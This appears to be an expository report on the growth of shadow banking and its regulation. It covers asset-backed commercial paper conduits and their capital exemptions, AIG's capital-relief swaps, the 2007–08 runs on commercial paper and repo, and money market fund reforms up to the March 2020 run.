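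Structured investment vehicles, or SIVs, worked in a similar way but relied less on their sponsors. Besides commercial paper, they sold medium-term notes and a small amount of capital notes, neither backed by a bank guarantee. In July 2007 those notes came to about $400 billion, compared with roughly $104 billion of SIV commercial paper. The sponsor's guarantee usually covered only about 25% of what the vehicle owed, according to an earlier version of the study by Acharya and colleagues. Regulators considered this a weaker kind of liquidity guarantee and did not require banks to hold capital against it.

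### Enron, FIN 46 and the rule of 2004

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in late 2001 after hiding debt in off-balance-sheet vehicles built much like conduits. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, then reviewed the treatment of all such vehicles. Its Interpretation No. 46 (FIN 46), issued in January 2003 and revised that December, required whoever bore most of a vehicle's risks or received most of its rewards to include the vehicle in their own accounts, regardless of who legally owned it.

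FIN 46 could have restored the full $800 million capital requirement for a sponsor with $10 billion of company loans in a conduit. The OCC, Federal Reserve Board, FDIC and OTS, the four federal agencies that supervised banks and thrifts, prevented this by issuing a temporary exemption in October 2003. Their *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004) made the exemption permanent the following July. A bank might now have to show a conduit's assets in its published accounts, but it could leave them out of its risk-weighted assets.

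The agencies reasoned that a sponsor usually faced only limited risk from its liquidity facility and any other support it gave. But they accepted that even a short-term liquidity facility exposed the bank to bad loans, because a conduit might use it to pass assets to the bank at the first sign of trouble. They had proposed a conversion factor of 20% for short-term facilities. Seven commenters said this was too high, and six of them suggested 5% to 10%. One warned that American banks would lose business to foreign banks and non-banks. The agencies settled on 10%, citing the amount of capital that banks themselves thought prudent and low past losses, which came from years when investors had kept renewing their paper.

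The same rule closed some smaller gaps. Banks could no longer reduce the charge by moving a facility into their trading accounts, where different capital rules applied. The agencies said they made this change partly to prevent arbitrage. A facility also lost its favourable factor if it could pay for assets 90 days overdue or for rated securities that had fallen below investment grade. The limit on downgraded securities mattered to "arbitrage" conduits, which bought securities to earn the difference between long-term and short-term interest rates. Asset Securitization Report's *ABCP how eligible is your liquidity*, a trade-press article written before the final rule, says most of these conduits' facilities could be used until an asset's rating fell to CCC, far below investment grade, and warns that a stricter limit would probably make such conduits uneconomic. The agencies adopted the stricter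 limit, with a year's grace, and the market kept growing.

The regulators left the zero factor in place for other short commitments, as the text for thrifts in the Federal Register (2004) shows. They also refused a request to exempt conduits from the leverage ratio, a simpler test that compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights. A consolidated conduit's assets would still have counted in that ratio, so American banks had a reason to remove conduits from their accounts altogether.

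Banks avoided consolidating their conduits by selling expected loss notes to outside investors. FIN 46, an accounting rule, required whoever bore most of a vehicle's expected loss to consolidate it. Expected loss is the probability of default multiplied by the loss if default occurs, so it was tiny for highly rated assets with almost no history of default. One industry estimate put the notes at 10 basis points of conduit assets, or $10 million for a $10 billion conduit. An investor who bought those notes took the first $10 million of losses, and the bank no longer had to consolidate the conduit, though it still bore nearly all losses beyond that. Acharya and colleagues cite research that found 13 banks restructured conduits this way, including almost every large American sponsor. Citibank ended up with less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

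In Europe, new international accounting standards also brought conduits back into banks' published accounts in the early 2000s, but most supervisors there left the capital calculation unchanged.

### Did the capital rule cause it?

Acharya and colleagues collected Moody's reports on 938 conduits from 2001 to 2009 and matched the sponsors with the accounts of large American and European banks. At the start of 2007, 301 conduits had $1.24 trillion of commercial paper outstanding. Commercial banks, which faced the strictest capital rules of any financial firms, sponsored the conduits that had issued 74% of it. Citigroup's conduits had issued $93 billion, slightly more than the bank's core capital, and ABN Amro's had issued $69 billion, more than twice that bank's core capital.

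The timing suggests that capital rules affected the market's growth. The market stopped growing in late 2001, around the time FASB began its review, and started growing again in late 2004. Paper with liquidity guarantees from commercial banks then rose from $500 billion to $900 billion by July 2007, while mortgage lenders and specialist finance firms did not increase their use of such guarantees. But the 2004 rule raised the conversion factor from zero to 10%, so the boom came after conduits had become slightly more expensive. The most likely explanation is that sponsors had feared a return to the full requirement and expanded once that risk had passed, though credit was also growing fast in those years for other reasons.

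Comparing banks with each other avoids some of this difficulty. Those with less capital made more use of these guarantees. The regulatory capital ratio is a poor measure of which banks were short of capital, because conduits inflated it, so Acharya and colleagues also used equity as a share of total assets. They tested this on 126 banks between 2000 and 2006. When a bank's equity ratio was 2.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), its liquidity-guaranteed paper was lower by about 10% of its equity, compared with an average of 25% of equity. They found no reliable link with the regulatory ratio, and none for credit guarantees, which saved no capital.

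This evidence is decent but has two weaknesses. Both measures depend on equity, so a bank that loses equity for any reason will tend to show a lower equity ratio and a higher conduit exposure. Credit-guaranteed paper also averaged only 1.8% of equity, so the check on credit guarantees had little to detect.

Chen (2022), in *Market Discipline and Regulatory Arbitrage*, found that among comparable American bank holding companies, those that gave liquidity guarantees had tier 1 ratios 1.2 to 2.6 percentage points higher than those that did not, even after correcting for the exemption. Chen argues that shareholders noticed the risk and marked down the banks' shares, which encouraged managers to hold more capital. The higher ratios don't fit the picture of banks short of capital, but the two studies can both be right, because a bank with many assets that carry low risk weights can have a high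 tier 1 ratio and still have little equity relative to its total assets. Chen also considers the exemption a loophole that let banks take excessive risk.

How little the conduits earned is, to my mind at least as telling as any regression.

Deutsche Bank reported fees of €6 million on commitments of €6.3 billion, and Bank of New York Mellon earned $3 million on $3.2 billion. Both earned about 10 cents a year per $100 committed. Acharya and colleagues estimate that holding the full 8% of capital would have cost 40 cents, turning that gain into a loss of 30 cents. Kashyap and colleagues' lower estimates of the cost of capital, 20 to 28 cents for the same eight points, would still have produced a loss. The exception is an American bank holding AAA securities, for which a 20% risk weight would have reduced the cost of full capital to about 8 cents, and a conduit might just have covered its costs.

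### The Spanish comparison

Supervisors in Spain and Portugal required the same capital for assets in a commercial paper conduit as for assets on the balance sheet. Acharya and colleagues point out that banks in those two countries sponsored no conduits. If banks elsewhere had set up conduits mainly to serve customers or to meet investors' demand for safe paper, we would expect some Spanish banks to have done so too.

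But Acharya and colleagues compare Spain with only two neighbouring countries and don't test other explanations. Supervisors who refuse one exemption are probably stricter in other ways, and Spanish banks may have had cheaper ways to raise money. The requirement also did not cover ordinary lending. Spanish banks lent heavily on property, and in 2012 Spain needed European money to rescue some of them. The comparison supports the claim that banks used conduits because doing so let them hold less capital, but it does not show that closing the loophole makes a banking system safe.

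### Who bore the losses

In August 2007 investors stopped renewing the conduits' commercial paper, and the guarantees on it came due. Acharya and colleagues traced what had happened to each type of guarantee by the end of 2008.

| Guarantee | When the sponsor had to repay | Share of paper, January 2007 | Share of paper in default by December 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Always | 13% | 0% |
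| Liquidity | Unless the assets were already in default | 61% | 0% |
| Extendible notes | As for liquidity, but the conduit could first delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days | 19% | 7.4% |
| SIV | As for liquidity, but for only part of the vehicle's debt | 7% | 16.6% |

Investors with a liquidity guarantee did exactly as well as those with a credit guarantee, although regulators had required banks to hold full capital against credit guarantees and little or none against liquidity guarantees. Overall, only 2.5% of the commercial paper defaulted. The true figure may be lower, because Acharya and colleagues counted a conduit as defaulting whenever they could find no statement that it had repaid its investors.

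Nobody published the total losses on conduit assets. If loss rates were between 5% and 15%, sponsors lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, and outside investors lost between about $2 billion and $5 billion. The totals depend on the assumed rates, but the split between banks and investors follows from the record of repayment. Share prices also suggest that the losses fell mainly on banks. Between 8 and 10 August 2007, a bank whose conduit paper equalled its equity lost about 1.1 percentage points more of its market value than a similar bank with no conduits. In the previous seven months, conduit exposure had made no measurable difference.

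An 8% capital requirement on conduit assets would have raised the 30 largest sponsors' combined required capital by $69 billion, or 6% of the capital they had. Some sponsors were far more exposed than the average. Sachsen Landesbank, a German public bank with $1.3 billion of core capital, had sponsored $12.5 billion of commercial paper. It could not honour its guarantees and needed a rescue on 17 August 2007, so part of the loss passed to the public.

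Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that all this evidence comes from after the fact. Managers may have misjudged the risk, as many others did. That would explain why banks bought the assets, but not why the guarantees took the form they did.

### AIG's swaps for European banks

European banks could also reduce their required capital without a conduit, by buying credit default swaps from the American insurer AIG. The seller of a swap receives a regular fee and promises to cover losses if borrowers default. AIG's swaps covered the "super senior" layer of a pool of loans, which would lose money only after defaults had wiped out every layer beneath it, including one safe enough for an AAA rating.

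The 1988 formula made no allowance for the safety of that top layer, so a bank needed as much capital per dollar for it as for the rest of the pool. But the formula cut a loan's risk weight to 20% if an OECD bank guaranteed it, and not if an insurer did. AIG therefore sold the swaps through a subsidiary, Banque AIG, that was legally a bank.

On average, a pool of company loans had to lose 24.7% of its value before AIG paid anything, according to *Regulatory Capital Transactions*, an internal AIG memorandum (Habayeb, 2008). For a $10 billion pool, the bank kept the risk of the first $2.47 billion in losses and needed about $198 million of capital for it. The other $7.53 billion now had a risk weight of 20% and needed about $120 million. The capital requirement fell from $800 million to about $318 million, even though hardly anyone expected the risk the bank had passed to AIG to matter.

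At the end of 2007 AIG had $379 billion of these swaps, $230 billion on company loans and $149 billion on home mortgages. Under the standard 1988 weights, they would have reduced the capital AIG's customers needed by roughly $18 billion. The Office of Thrift Supervision, the group's American supervisor, recorded in its *Targeted Review of AIG* (2007) that AIG's super senior swaps of all kinds had grown from $361 billion to $467 billion in a year, and judged the risk low.

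Habayeb is frank that customers bought the capital-relief swaps to hold less capital. AIG negotiated the fee according to how much capital the customer would save and how badly the customer needed it, rather than using a model of credit risk. Hypo Real Estate, a German lender under pressure in December 2007, paid 30 basis points. Customers also cancelled $54 billion of swaps in early 2008, even though the market price of credit protection had risen sharply and their existing contracts were a bargain. One of the cancelled swaps covered the pool with the most defaults in the company-loan portfolio. The memorandum was about how to value the swaps, so AIG had an interest in arguing that they would end soon, but the cancellations are still hard to explain if the banks had wanted insurance.

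AIG expected most of the remaining swaps to end within 12 to 18 months. At the end of March 2009, it still had $192.6 billion of them and warned that it might remain exposed for longer than it had planned. The collateral demands that drained AIG's cash in 2008, which AIG put at $16.1 billion by the end of July, came from a separate "multi-sector" portfolio exposed to the American mortgage market. But both portfolios had the same parent. If Banque AIG had failed, the loans would have returned to their full risk weight, and the bank in the example would have had to find another $482 million of capital in the middle of a crisis.

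### What Basel II and Basel III changed

Basel II, the revised accord that European countries were adopting in 2007 and 2008, let banks hold less capital against a super senior layer because it was safe. Banks no longer had to pay AIG to get a lower requirement, which is largely why the trade ended. The change was gradual, because a bank moving to the new method could not at first cut its requirement below 95% of the old one. That floor then fell to 90%, and later to 85%.

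Basel II's standard method raised the factor on conduits' short liquidity facilities from zero to 20%, but a liquidity guarantee still needed only a fifth as much capital as a credit guarantee. The method also lowered the risk weights on highly rated securities, which offset part of the increase. American banks were still under the older rules when the crisis began, and their regulators announced the end of the conduit exemption in January 2010, according to Chen.

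The Basel Committee had by then raised the factor to 50% for facilities of any length, which ended the advantage of the 364-day line. The capital requirement for $10 billion of company loans became $400 million. Basel III, agreed in 2010, added an international leverage ratio and a liquidity rule that requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold securities to survive 30 days of withdrawals. The bank must count in full any conduit paper it backs that falls due within those 30 days. A sponsor whose $10 billion conduit had to replace all its paper within a month could need up to $10 billion of liquid assets as well as the capital.

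## The runs on commercial paper and repo in 2007 and 2008, and what had made these markets grow

The run that triggered the banks' guarantees began with American Home Mortgage, a mortgage lender that was not a bank. It filed for bankruptcy on 6 August 2007, and its commercial paper vehicle, Broadhollow, used its contractual right to delay repayment. On 9 August the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three of its funds because it could no longer value their American subprime mortgage securities, which were backed by loans to people with weak credit records. The European Central Bank supplied $130 billion to the money market that day and $84 billion the next, when the Federal Reserve also intervened. Overnight rates on American asset-backed paper still jumped above 6%.

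### The run on commercial paper

Almost $1.2 trillion of this paper was outstanding in the United States just before the run. The total fell by $190 billion in August and by another $160 billion before the end of the year. Covitz, Liang and Suarez (2009), in *The Evolution of a Financial Crisis*, traced the fall through records of nearly 700,000 sales of paper by about 350 programmes (conduits, SIVs and similar vehicles). They defined a run on a programme as starting in a week when more than 10% of its paper fell due and it sold none, and ending in the week it sold some again.

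Before August, fewer than 5% of programmes met this test in a typical week, and those that did usually recovered soon. By the end of September more than 30% were in a run, and by December about 40%. Hardly any of them ever sold paper again. The measure probably understates the trouble, because it leaves out programmes that still sold a little paper at very high interest rates.

Programmes that held mortgages shrank most. Individual mortgage lenders used some programmes to hold loans before securitising them, and these shrank from $23 billion in July to $2 billion in December. SIVs lost about 80% of their paper. Multi-seller conduits, which buy loans and unpaid bills from many companies, had no subprime mortgages and lost only about 10%.

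But mortgages do not fully explain the runs. SIVs and the "securities arbitrage" conduits that banks sponsored held much the same assets. The rating agency Moody's reported that private mortgage securities made up about a quarter of the assets of each, and outsiders could rarely find out which securities they held. Investors ran on the SIVs, whose sponsors guaranteed only part of their debt, but not on the arbitrage conduits, whose sponsors had promised to cover all of their paper. Covitz and colleagues controlled for the type of sponsor and the credit rating, so the bank's promise is the most likely reason for the difference.

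In the first weeks, even programmes with good guarantees sometimes faced runs. During August and September, programmes of every kind were more likely to face a run than their assets, sponsors, ratings and contract terms would predict. This extra risk largely disappeared from October. It rose and fell with the Libor–OIS spread, the gap between the rate banks charged each other for three-month unsecured loans and the expected overnight rate. *Securitized banking and the run on repo* (Gorton and Metrick, 2012) reports that the spread had stayed near 8 basis points for months, then reached 40 on 9 August and 96 on 10 September.

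Investors may have doubted that banks could honour all their guarantees at once, since a promise to lend $10 billion is worth less if the same bank has made ten of them. Or they may have known too little about what they owned and needed a few weeks to find out. In July, Moody's had published a report on SIVs titled "An Oasis of Calm in the Subprime Maelstrom". Covitz and colleagues could not tell the two explanations apart, and both may be true.

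Sponsors now had to lend to their conduits or buy the assets, as they had promised. A bank whose conduit held $10 billion of company loans had to find most of that money within about a month. Once it had bought the loans, it also needed the $800 million of capital that the conduit had allowed it to avoid holding. Banks that expected such calls hoarded cash and became reluctant to lend to each other. In Canada, where the guarantees were apparently narrower, some banks reportedly refused to pay.

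The sponsors' sources of cash depended on how much protection they had at home. *How Do Global Banks Scramble for Liquidity?* (Acharya, Afonso and Kovner, 2013) reports that American commercial banks raised deposits and borrowed from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a government-sponsored network that lends to banks and thrifts. Foreign banks, which sponsored about 40% of the American paper, had little access to either. They cut their overnight lending to other banks and borrowed at the Federal Reserve's new loan auctions. The flow of money into deposits was the reversal that Goodhart had predicted, but it didn't help sponsors that had no insured American deposits.

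### Repo and the haircut

Investment banks relied more on repo, a short-term loan in the form of a sale. A dealer (a firm that buys and sells securities on its own account) sells a bond to an investor today and agrees to buy it back, often the next day, for slightly more. The difference is the interest. The investor lends less than the bond is worth in case the dealer fails and the bond's price drops, and the haircut is that gap as a percentage of the bond's value:

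*haircut = 1 − loan ÷ value of the securities*

With a haircut of 2%, a dealer can borrow $98 against $100 of securities and must put up $2 of its own money. If the haircut rises to 20%, it can borrow only $80 and must put up $20. If the dealer has only its original $2, it can keep just $10 of securities, financed with $8 of repo, and must sell the other $90. If other dealers are selling the same bonds and the price falls by 2% before it has sold any, it loses its $2. The higher haircut takes $18 of funding from the dealer, just as a withdrawal of deposits would, even though nobody has defaulted.

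The big American investment banks (Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns) were securities firms, so they answered to the SEC rather than to bank supervisors. They ran most of their business without insured deposits or a standing right to borrow from the Federal Reserve. At the end of 2006 they had pledged as collateral about $660 billion of the $1.38 trillion of securities and other financial instruments they owned, according to figures that Gorton and Metrick took largely from company accounts. The examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy later wrote that the firm had to borrow tens or hundreds of billions of dollars in repo every day to open for business. The assets of American broker-dealers grew from less than 5% of those of commercial banks in 1990 to close to 25% by 2007.

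Repo lenders can also sell their collateral immediately when an American borrower goes bankrupt. An automatic stay normally keeps a bankrupt company's creditors from seizing its property while the court decides who gets what, but repo lenders gained an exemption in the 1980s. American Home Mortgage, the lender whose failure helped start the commercial paper run, challenged the exemption by suing Lehman, but the court upheld it.

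This protection lets a lender pay less attention to the borrower and more to the collateral. That works well when the collateral is Treasury bonds, which are easy to sell. The protection helps a money market fund much less if the fund is left with a mortgage bond it cannot sell, especially since SEC rules limit how many such securities it may own.

### Did lenders run on repo?

Gorton and Metrick argue that the whole crisis was a run on repo. Their data cover the haircuts that dealer banks applied to each other on nine kinds of collateral, mostly securitised debt, with some corporate bonds but no Treasuries. The average haircut rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50% in late 2008. They also found that the prices of securities with no link to subprime mortgages, such as those backed by car loans and credit card debts, fell when the Libor–OIS spread widened but were not reliably connected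 to an index of subprime prices. They infer that lenders had begun to worry about the banks that might have to hand over the collateral, though they describe the link as a correlation.

If the haircut index applies to the whole market, the funding shortfall looks very large. Several rough estimates put the American repo market at about $10 trillion, and Gorton and Metrick calculate that an average haircut of 20% would leave a market that size $2 trillion short of funding.

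But the index cannot support an estimate for the whole market. It gives each kind of collateral the same weight, because nobody had data on the amounts, and it assigns a 100% haircut to any kind that lenders stopped accepting. In 2008 the average haircut was 0.9% on good corporate bonds, 17% on highly rated mortgage securities and 68% on subprime and other securities without a market price. Much of the $10 trillion was also lent against Treasuries, or was the same money passing from one dealer to the next. ICMA, the trade association for the international bond market, also sees fundamental flaws in the index's calibration. Its members had a stake in the question, because the argument had encouraged proposals for compulsory minimum haircuts.

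In another market, tri-party repo, money market funds and other investors with cash lend to dealers through a clearing bank, which looks after the collateral. *Sizing Up Repo* (Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov, 2014) reports how much was lent there by money market funds and by securities lenders, which lend out shares and bonds for cash and then invest the cash. These two groups made more than half of all tri-party loans.

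The funds and securities lenders lent mostly against Treasuries and securities backed by government agencies. They lent only $196 billion against private asset-backed securities, which financed about 4% of all such securities outstanding, while commercial paper financed 23%. From the middle of 2007 to the middle of 2009, short-term funding for private asset-backed securities fell by $1.4 trillion. Commercial paper accounted for $662 billion of the fall, repo for $182 billion, and the funds and securities lenders' direct holdings for the remaining amount, roughly $550 billion.

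Repo lending against these securities collapsed to about $14 billion in early 2009, so there was a run on that collateral, though it was much smaller than the run on commercial paper. It also came later than the haircuts suggest. The cash lenders' repo against private securities kept growing until Bear Stearns failed in March 2008, although Schroth, Suarez and Taylor (2014) date the run on repo to September 2007.

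Copeland, Martin and Walker (2011), in *Repo Runs*, studied the tri-party repo market from July 2008 to January 2010 and found both haircuts and total funding surprisingly stable. The exception was Lehman, whose funding fell sharply in September 2008. Copeland and colleagues conclude in the final version of the paper that there was no system-wide run. Their data begin four months after Bear Stearns failed, so they don't show how lenders behaved earlier.

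The studies disagree mostly because they cover different lenders. Dealers negotiate haircuts with each other trade by trade, while tri-party haircuts are set in custody agreements that the parties seldom revise. A nervous dealer can ask for a larger haircut, whereas a nervous money market fund is more likely to stop lending. Stable tri-party haircuts are therefore poor evidence that lenders were calm, and Copeland and colleagues themselves suggest that a run in this market may arrive suddenly, like an old-fashioned bank run. Total funding could stay steady because most of it was repo against Treasuries and agency securities, where Krishnamurthy and colleagues found no run.

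A fall of $182 billion could still do great damage because it was concentrated in a few firms. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup depended most on private collateral, and the loss was large compared with their funding needs. The dealers that relied most on such collateral were later the heaviest users of the Federal Reserve's emergency loans. That does not prove that repo lenders caused them to nearly fail, because a dealer that is already weak may have nothing better to pledge and will also be losing clients and other sources of funding.

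Nobody knows how much dealers cut their lending to each other and to hedge funds, because no one collected the data. If that lending fell a great deal, the larger haircuts may have done serious harm. In that case, frightened dealers would have been cutting credit to their customers to protect themselves, which is different from a bank run.

### Three explanations for the growth

The relative size of the two runs also matters to the debate over why shadow banking grew. Commercial banks stood behind much of the asset-backed paper, while investment banks were the main users of repo. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore see their results as support for the view that banks built much of the system to reduce their capital requirements. Pacces and Nabilou (2017) take this view of shadow banking as a whole in *The Law and Economics of Shadow Banking*, describing it as simply banking done in a way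 that avoids regulatory constraints.

The main rival explanation is that these markets grew because companies and others with large amounts of cash wanted a safe place to keep it. Before the crisis, deposit insurance covered only $100,000 per depositor at each bank, so a company with $500 million would have needed accounts at 5,000 banks to insure all of it. Repo offered such a company something close to an insured deposit, with a bond as collateral in place of a government guarantee.

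Gorton and Metrick think repo grew mainly because these cash holdings grew, and the economist Zoltan Pozsar has made a similar argument about what he calls institutional cash pools. By 2003 institutional investors managed $47 trillion worldwide, nearly as much as the $49 trillion of assets at commercial banks. The average American industrial company held 10.5% of its assets in cash in 1980 and 23.2% in 2006. That average counts every company equally, whatever its size, and for all listed companies taken together the share was only about 10.5% in 2004. Still, investors and companies had a lot of cash that they wanted to keep somewhere safe overnight. According to Gorton and Metrick, the world did not have enough AAA debt to meet this demand, so banks created more by securitising loans.

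Lawyers have a third explanation, which is that the state did much to create these markets. Ramos Muñoz (2016), in *Shadow Banking*, argues that firms used rules and institutions lawmakers had created for their benefit, rather than evading the rules as the usual account has it. He says shadow banking became the financial system itself, partly through policy choices. The repo exemption from the automatic stay fits this account well, as do the SEC rule that let money market funds keep a one-dollar share price and the capital exemption that American regulators gave conduits in 2004. Each made it easier for private short-term debt to serve as money.

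### What the evidence can separate

Arbitrage best explains the growth of the conduits, as the evidence from contracts, from banks with little equity and from Spain has shown. It explains much less of the growth in repo. Cash lenders in that market lent mostly against Treasuries and agency securities, for which the 1988 formula required little or no capital, so moving these securities from a bank to a dealer would have saved hardly any capital. Other costs to banks, such as deposit insurance premiums and the leverage ratio, could have made dealers cheaper. But the most natural reason for a pension fund or a company to lend overnight against a Treasury bond is to keep its cash safe.

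Saving bank capital cannot have been the only motive, even in commercial paper. Covitz and colleagues found that programmes with non-bank sponsors, such as mortgage lenders and asset managers, more than doubled to $400 billion between 2004 and 2007, growing faster than the rest. These sponsors had no bank capital requirement to avoid. The capital rule may still have helped some of them by making the guarantees they bought from banks cheap, but many offered investors weaker protection and still found buyers.

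Prices also give some support to the demand explanation. The American market nearly doubled between 2004 and 2007, yet in the first seven months of 2007 overnight paper paid on average only 2 to 6 basis points more than the Federal Reserve's target rate. Banks should have had to pay more if investors had been reluctant to buy, so investors were evidently happy to hold the paper. This is only modest evidence, because a bank guarantee would also keep the rate low, and the price records do not go back to 2004 to show whether the rate had been rising.

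The rise in corporate cash looks more like drift. A study of seven industrialised countries from 1991 to 2008, cited by Gorton and Metrick, found it in all of them except Japan, so a single country's banking rules could not have caused it. But conduits were missing in Spain and Portugal, where the capital rule gave them no advantage. Demand therefore probably explains why so much money was available, and the rules explain why so much of it went through vehicles that banks guaranteed but held little capital against.

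The legal explanation is harder to test, because lawmakers often acted after a market had begun to grow. Most large companies had changed their bylaws to allow repo by the mid-1970s, before lawmakers exempted it from the automatic stay. Gorton and Metrick call that exemption a primary driver of repo's growth, and it may well have been, but it can't explain how the market started.

Older banking rules probably explain part of the demand for safe short-term assets. State and local governments began using repo in the early 1970s, when interest rates were high. Banks could not pay interest on checking balances, and the shortest interest-bearing time deposit lasted 30 days. A city treasurer who needed the money in a week could earn interest on it through repo but not from a bank deposit.

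## Money market funds: two runs and three reforms, 2008–2026

Money market funds were the main buyers of the conduits' paper, and in 2007 some of them lost money on it. The asset managers that ran the funds covered the losses, so shareholders lost nothing. By September 2008 the funds held a record $3.5 trillion, and only one, a small fund for institutions, had ever fallen below a dollar a share, according to the Los Angeles Times (2008).

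### Why a fixed price rewards leaving first

The SEC had warned in 1977 that a fixed share price can favour investors who leave over those who stay. If a fund with 100 shares loses $1 of its $100 to a default, and the holders of 40 shares then withdraw at a dollar each, the other 60 shares are worth 98.3 cents each, a loss of 1.7% instead of 1%. If the holders of 80 shares withdraw, the other 20 are worth 95 cents each. The same arithmetic applies to anything redeemable at a fixed price but backed by assets that can lose value, including the stablecoins of the 2020s.

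Leaving also costs little. Prime funds lend mainly to banks and companies, while government funds hold government debt and repo backed by it. If a prime fund pays 0.2 percentage points a year more, an investor with $1 million who switches to a government fund gives up about $5.50 of interest a day. If she thinks there is one chance in a thousand that tomorrow she will be holding the 98.3-cent shares, her expected loss from staying another day is about $17. So she should leave even if she is almost sure that the fund is sound.

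### The Reserve Primary Fund

By 2008 the original money market fund, which Brown and Bent had started in 1972, was called the Reserve Primary Fund. On Friday 12 September it had $62.6 billion in assets, including $785 million of Lehman Brothers debt, according to InvestmentNews' *Huge money market fund ‘breaks the buck’*. Lehman filed for bankruptcy the following Monday. The next day the fund's trustees valued the Lehman debt at zero and cut the share price to 97 cents.

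The Lehman debt was only 1.25% of the fund, so if everyone had stayed, a share would still have been worth nearly 99 cents. But investors had been pulling out since Monday, and by Tuesday the fund reportedly had about $23 billion left (ThinkAdvisor's *Original Money Market Fund Breaks the Buck* (2008)). The $785 million loss was about 3.4% of that, which explains the 97-cent share price. The withdrawals had therefore raised the loss on each remaining share from 1.25% to about 3.4%.

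The fund announced that investors who had asked for their money before 3 p.m. on Tuesday would get a dollar a share, and that those who asked later might have to wait up to seven days. The wait was much longer. A year later, Crane Data (2009) was still reporting on a coming final payout, and investors could expect to recover about 99 cents on the dollar. A company that had put its payroll money in the fund was probably harmed more by losing access to the cash than by losing the last cent.

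Investors then ran on similar funds, including those that had owned no Lehman debt. Institutional prime funds, which serve companies and other organisations, lost about 30% of their assets in roughly two weeks (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*). Much of the money went to government funds. The Treasury stopped the run by temporarily guaranteeing money market fund investments, and the Federal Reserve financed banks' purchases of commercial paper from the funds (SEC, *Statement on the Adoption of Money Market Fund Reforms*). Savers in the 1970s had given up deposit insurance to earn more in a fund, but the 2008 guarantee gave fund investors something very like it, for which the funds had paid no premiums beforehand.

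### The liquidity minimums of 2010

The SEC's first reform, in 2010, set the first minimums for the liquid assets of money market funds. A prime fund had to keep at least 10% of its assets in holdings it could turn into cash within a day, and at least 30% in holdings it could turn into cash within a week. The second group, called weekly liquid assets, includes Treasury debt and any loan that falls due within the week. The SEC also cut the maximum average maturity of a fund's holdings from 90 days to 60 and made funds disclose more about what they owned.

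A fund with more cash can pay more departing investors before it has to sell assets at a bad price. That slows a run and may calm investors enough to prevent one. But the new minimum would not have saved the Reserve Primary Fund, which lost more than 60% of its assets in two working days. The SEC had kept the one-dollar price, so an investor who suspected a loss still had good reason to leave before others did. Investors ran on prime funds again in 2011.

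Economists proposed stronger remedies. One was to make funds hold capital, as banks do. In the earlier example, an extra $1 of capital would have absorbed the whole loss, so nobody would have gained by leaving. Another was to hold back a small part of each investor's recent balance for a time after she withdrew, so that she would share any loss discovered soon afterwards. In 2012 the SEC's chair could not get a majority of the five commissioners to support a tougher reform, and the commission did not act again until 2014.

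### The floating price and the 30% line

The reform of July 2014, which took effect in October 2016, had two main parts. First, institutional prime and tax-exempt funds (the latter hold state and local government debt) had to give up the fixed price. In the example, the 40 who leave would get 99 cents a share, or $39.60 in all. That would leave $59.40 for the other 60 shares, also 99 cents each.

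A floating price deals with losses that have already happened, but it does less about the cost of the withdrawals themselves. If the fund pays departing investors at today's price and then has to sell commercial paper cheaply over the next few days to restore its cash, the remaining investors bear that cost. Investors therefore still have some first-mover advantage.

The second part of the reform was supposed to slow withdrawals once a run had begun. If weekly liquid assets fell below 30% of a fund's total assets, the fund could charge departing investors a fee of up to 2%. It could also refuse all withdrawals, known as putting up a "gate", for up to 10 business days in any 90-day period. Government funds did not have to adopt either part.

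SEC chair Mary Jo White said that fees and gates would reduce the risk of runs, but Commissioner Kara Stein thought they might cause runs. She warned that as a gate became more likely, investors would have "a strong incentive to rush to redeem ahead of others", and that a gate at one fund could frighten investors in all the others. Several academic papers made the same argument around that time. Two of the five commissioners voted against the reform.

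A simple example illustrates Stein's objection. Suppose a fund has $100 of assets, $38 of them weekly liquid, and pays departing investors only from those liquid assets, with nothing else falling due. After investors withdraw $11.40, the fund has $26.60 of liquid assets out of $88.60 in total, or 30%. In a serious run, with withdrawals of about 3% a day, that takes four days. A fund that starts with $50 of liquid assets can pay out $28.60 before it reaches 30%, which takes about ten days. An investor who needs to avoid being locked out therefore has reason to check the published figure every morning and to leave the first fund well before the second.

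Investors moved about a trillion dollars from prime funds to government funds before the rules took effect. A company treasurer who switched kept the one-dollar share price and avoided the risk of a fee or gate, but earned slightly less interest. By the end of 2019, government funds held 69% of the industry's $4.3 trillion and prime funds held 28%, according to *The Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility* (2022).

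This was Goodhart's boundary problem within a single industry, since the reform penalised one kind of fund and investors moved their money to a closely related kind. They moved it just before a known date, which suggests that the rule was the main cause. Unlike the moves into conduits, this one took money towards safer assets. The shift hurt the banks and companies that had borrowed from prime funds, because they had to find other lenders.

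### March 2020

The pandemic was the first serious test of the 2014 rules. Between 9 and 20 March 2020, investors withdrew $96 billion from institutional prime funds, again about 30% of their assets. The market for the funds' commercial paper had practically frozen, so a fund could either sell at very poor prices or draw down its liquid assets toward the 30% threshold.

Li and colleagues, four economists at the Federal Reserve, tested whether the line itself made investors leave. They compared each institutional prime fund's daily flows with its weekly liquid assets two days earlier, the latest figure investors could have seen. The two were strongly related during the run, but not in the month before it. During the run, a fund with weekly liquid assets 6.5 percentage points lower (one standard deviation) lost an extra 0.9% of its assets a day compared with normal times, about a third of the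 average daily outflow.

The effect was also larger for funds closer to the threshold. For funds with less than 40% in weekly liquid assets, the same 6.5-point difference was associated with an extra outflow of about 2% a day, a third more than for funds above 50%.

Several checks by Li and colleagues suggest that investors were reacting to the 30% threshold for fees and gates, rather than simply leaving the funds with the least cash. The share of assets a fund could turn into cash within a day had no measurable effect on outflows, although it should have mattered at least as much if investors had been worried about cash. No fee or gate depended on that share. Outflows also did not speed up near 30% in the 2008 run, before the threshold existed, but funds did not publish daily figures then, so this comparison uses an approximation. The result also held when they used only the changes in liquidity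 that came from the dates on which a fund's existing loans happened to fall due.

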